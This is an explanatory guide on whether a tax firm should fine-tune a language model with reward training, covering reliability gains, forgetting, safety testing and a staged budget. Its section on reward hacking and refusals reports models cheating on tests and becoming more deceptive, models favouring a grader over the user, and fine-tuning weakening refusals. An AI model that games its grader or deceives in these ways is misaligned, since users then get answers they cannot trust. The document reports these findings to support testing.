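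The training tasks were ones on which the base model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026). The model's average success rate on the test tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, which looks much less impressive than the jump from 38 to 107 tasks passed every time. The two figures are compatible, because passing 20 times in a row is very sensitive to small improvements:

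- At a success rate of 90%, the chance of 20 passes is 0.9²⁰ = 12%.
- At a success rate of 99%, it is 0.99²⁰ = 82%.

The number of tasks that the model solved at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Training therefore made the model more dependable without extending the range of tasks it could do. This is still valuable to a business, since staff who can't rely on a model have to check everything it does. (Microsoft's blog post describes the test tasks as unlike the training tasks, but the documentation for its code describes them as new tasks from the same domains.)

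*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found a similar pattern in 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It compared each model with its starting model on physics and mathematics problems, with a fixed limit on answer length. Some of the gain came from finishing within the limit. Where the starting model could already do that, the gain came from being right more often. The trained models rarely solved problems that their starting models had failed in all eight attempts.

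*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) shows how an average can hide this. Noukhovitch grouped the 30 problems of AIME 2025 by how often Olmo 3 7B solved them before training. The solve rate for the easiest group started at 22.7% and rose a great deal. Most of the problems the model had failed in all 32 attempts before training were still unsolved in 32 attempts afterwards.

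Other experiments suggest that the limit isn't absolute. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped most when the model had seen a moderate number of difficult problems in pretraining. In that case, the share of even harder problems the model solved within 128 attempts rose by more than 22 percentage points. Reinforcement learning added little when pretraining had already covered the difficult problems well. Users are therefore likely to gain most on tasks the model has partly mastered.

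### Comparison with simpler methods

Training can save a lot of compute compared with taking the best of several answers. In the Hugging Face experiment, four copies of a small model each hold a number from 1 to 99 and exchange messages until one of them submits all the numbers in order. The untrained team solved 37.5% of the puzzles with eight tries at each and used about 103,000 tokens per puzzle. The trained team solved about 82% on the first try and used about 8,000 tokens per puzzle. But a one-line program could solve this artificial puzzle, so the margin may be smaller on real work.

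Better prompts and tools can also produce large gains. The software company C3 AI has an internal programming system that public training data doesn't cover. According to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), C3 AI first tried retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. This passed only 11% of the company's own coding tests, while frontier models with agents and tools passed about 60% without extra training. C3 AI still chose to train its own models, partly because the agents took about two minutes per response. The figures come from C3 AI, which uses the trained model in its products.

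Supervised fine-tuning is the closest alternative to GRPO. A user with a grader can sample answers from the model, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. This is simpler than GRPO, but the model learns nothing from the wrong answers. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) proposes a test of how much of GRPO's advantage comes from the method and how much from the choice of prompts. In the test, both methods use prompts that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't. The paper predicts, but does not show, that GRPO will still do better, though only modestly, because well-chosen prompts will give supervised fine-tuning most of the same benefit. Choosing prompts this way is easy enough to try with either method.

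In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026), expert examples raised a small web agent's score by 30 points on tasks where GRPO brought no gain. The paper recommends checking before training whether the agent's randomly sampled attempts have a higher success rate on held-out tasks than attempts in which it always picks its most likely next token. If they don't, the paper advises spending the money on examples instead.

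That test takes little compute and is worth running, but the evidence for it comes from one kind of agent. Picking the most likely token often beats a typical random attempt, even on tasks where training later helps, so a bad result suggests that training may fail but doesn't prove it.

The two kinds of training also work well in sequence. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes runs where reward training could hardly get started without supervised fine-tuning, because the base model followed the task instructions so badly that almost all its answers scored very low. Bansal's model had a similar problem before it was trained on the worked examples. When a model nearly always fails, it makes sense to start with examples, and rewards are a reasonable next step once it succeeds some of the time.

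Reward training is therefore most useful when the task is frequent, a program can check the answers and the model already succeeds sometimes. OpenAI adds that the best opportunities are tasks on which experts agree but frontier models struggle. Its early users mostly trained models to write code, extract facts from messy documents or apply complicated rules. The tax firm's questions involve applying complicated rules, but they may not come up often enough to justify the cost.

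### Why new facts need another method

Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model new facts because the model has to produce a fact by chance before training can reinforce it. *Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules* (Leung, 2026) describes a project where a model learned facts and the skill of using them from different kinds of training. Leung wanted Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model, to use a company's private names for its equipment.

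After supervised fine-tuning, the model could give the right name if the question contained the word "tag". Otherwise, it made up a plausible one, such as "SupplyAirStaticPressureSetpoint". More supervised training didn't fix this, but GRPO did, with about 250 lines of reward code and a quarter of a pass through the data. The model had already learned the names from examples, and it learned from the rewards when to use them.

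Facts that change, such as the current rules the tax firm uses, are better kept in the prompt, partly because training can make the model better at using them there. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), adding relevant knowledge to the prompt helped models trained by reward more than it helped base models, especially on hard problems.

Thomson Reuters went much further to teach a model its field. Lorica reports that the company continued pretraining a Qwen model on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other material, then trained it in several further stages. The final run cost less than $450,000 in compute, but the company estimates that the whole two-year effort cost about $40 million, including staff and infrastructure. The model handles only 5–10% of the AI work in the company's legal product, mainly analyzing large numbers of documents, while commercial and smaller models do the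 rest.

### What the model may lose

Before building its own model, Thomson Reuters tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA tuning. The tuned models got better at the target tasks but worse at others, which shows that a small adapter can damage other abilities even though the original weights stay frozen. This was probably supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that reward training would have done the same.

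Reward training usually causes less of this damage, probably because the model learns from its own answers. Hoy and colleagues' model, for example, lost no general knowledge after GRPO training on four tasks in a row.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* found that supervised fine-tuning made models worse at reasoning on unfamiliar problems and that reward training restored much of that ability, according to a summary published by Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Reward training didn't take the models beyond what they could do before, and it failed to restore the ability if the supervised stage had been too short or too long. A user who trains on examples first should therefore save several versions of the model during that stage and try reward training from more than one.

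A model that forgets less can still forget some of what it knew, and Dai and colleagues' model seemed to get worse at mathematics problems outside its training set. Training can also reduce a quality that the reward doesn't measure, as it did with accuracy in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. The tax firm is more likely to have this second problem. A model that learns to end every answer with a definite figure may stop mentioning that the client left out an important fact.

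LoRA makes such losses easier to contain. If the adapter makes the model worse at writing letters, the firm can switch it on only for tax calculations and use the original model for everything else. But this doesn't help if the adapter makes the calculations themselves less careful.

### Reward hacking and refusals

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave worse on others. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests became more deceptive in unrelated situations. That experiment used a large lab's training set-up, and it is unclear how often a short LoRA run on a narrow business task would have a similar effect.

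*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI about reward seekers, which are models that come to prioritise pleasing the grader over doing the task. The method gives a model invented documents about what its grader likes and what someone else, such as the user, likes, and then tests whose preferences it follows. If reward training creates reward seekers, later versions of the model should follow the grader's preferences more often. The test didn't find this effect in Olmo 3, an open model. The result is reassuring, but it comes from one attempt on one family of models and covers only one kind of bad behaviour.

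A trait can spread during training even if the grader never looks at it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that make some traits more common. The simplest one follows from the advantages in GRPO. Suppose that both correct answers about the van leave out a warning to keep the receipts, and so do two of the six wrong ones. The average advantage of the four answers without the warning is

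(2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4 = +0.58

while each of the other four, all wrong, has −0.58. The update will tend to make the warning rarer, although leaving it out did nothing to make the figures correct. Over many questions, coincidences like this should cancel out. They won't if the trait really does go with higher scores, for instance because shorter answers are less likely to hit the length limit.

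Fine-tuning of any kind can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even if the training data is harmless.

Who checks for these problems depends on how the user trains. A managed service may test the new model for safety, as OpenAI did before it let customers use one. Such tests look for generally harmful output, not for careless tax advice. With a training API or its own hardware, a firm should assume that nobody else will test the adapter. On any route, it should run these tests on the model before and after training, with the same prompts and settings:

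- **The task itself.** Run each held-out question several times, and record both the average score and how many questions the model gets right every time.
- **Nearby tasks.** Have the model write and summarise some ordinary letters, and let an accountant compare the versions without knowing which model wrote them.
- **Questions with no good answer.** Leave out a fact that the calculation needs, and check that the model still asks for it.
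- **Requests it should refuse.** Ask it to backdate an invoice or hide income, along with some more general harmful requests.
- **Tricks that fool the grader.** Count answers that list every rule or contain several figures.

Thirty to fifty prompts for each of these are enough to reveal a large change, but not a small one. A firm that lets clients talk to the model directly needs to test it much more thoroughly.

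### A plan and budget for the tax firm

The firm should do the cheapest steps first, since most of the cost is staff time and the firm may not need to train the model at all. Microsoft similarly recommends testing the untrained model and working on the prompt before any training, in its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning. It also advises users to check the grader on real inputs as well as invented ones.

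The budget below assumes that accountants and developers cost $100 an hour, and that an accountant needs five minutes to check each question and disguise the client. The times are rough guesses, and a firm with untidy files could need twice as long.

| Stage | Work | Cost | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample | Prepare 100 training questions, and have a second accountant answer 30 of them | $1,300 | The accountants disagree on more than six of the 30 |
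| 2. Prompt | Give a frontier model the current rules and improve the instructions | $850 | The drafts are already good enough to use |
| 3. Trial | Sample eight answers to each of the 100 questions from an open-weight model | $200 | Fewer than 30 questions get both right and wrong answers |
| 4. Data and grader | Prepare the other 400 questions, then build and test the grader | $4,900 | The grader still accepts obvious tricks after repairs |
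| 5. Training | Run up to ten short runs, and read answers between them | $3,900 | Three runs at different learning rates bring no gain on validation questions |
| 6. Final test | Compare the tuned model with the frontier model on the 100 held-out questions | $800 | The tuned model is no better |

Compute makes up about 5% of the $11,950 total. The budget includes $500 for ten training runs at $50 each, based on the Hugging Face experiment, which took about five hours on two H200 GPUs. This is a high estimate, since the same run could cost about $4 at a training API's token prices, and *Tina*'s best run cost $9.

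The firm can answer most of the important questions in the first three stages, which cost $2,350. If the accountants disagree too often in the first stage, they should rewrite the questions or choose a narrower task. In the second, the firm has to use a provider whose data terms allow disguised client questions, or run an open-weight model in the office. If the remaining mistakes come from missing rules, the firm should add those rules to the prompt instead of training the model.

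The third stage can fail in two ways. If the model gets nearly everything right, training has little left to improve. If it gets nearly everything wrong, the firm can try a larger model or first train on worked examples. With a threshold of 30 mixed questions, about 120 of the 400 training questions would be useful, which is probably just enough for a first run.

Whether the last three stages are worth $9,600 depends mostly on how many questions the firm gets. Suppose a wrong draft takes up an extra 15 minutes of an accountant's time, worth $25, and the tuned model is right ten percentage points more often than the frontier model with a good prompt. Training then saves $2.50 per question. Renting a GPU during office hours to run the model costs about $225 a month.

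With 1,000 questions a month, the firm saves $2,275 a month after rent and recovers its money in a little over four months. With 100 questions, it saves $25 a month and would need 32 years. Even if it already owned a graphics card, it would need more than three years at that lower volume, and by then a newer general model would probably outperform the tuned one.

A firm with only 500 past questions on file probably gets closer to 100 a month than 1,000, so it should expect to stop after the second stage, with a better prompt and 100 checked questions for testing each new model. The calculation would change if several firms shared the cost, or if a software company trained one model for hundreds of them.
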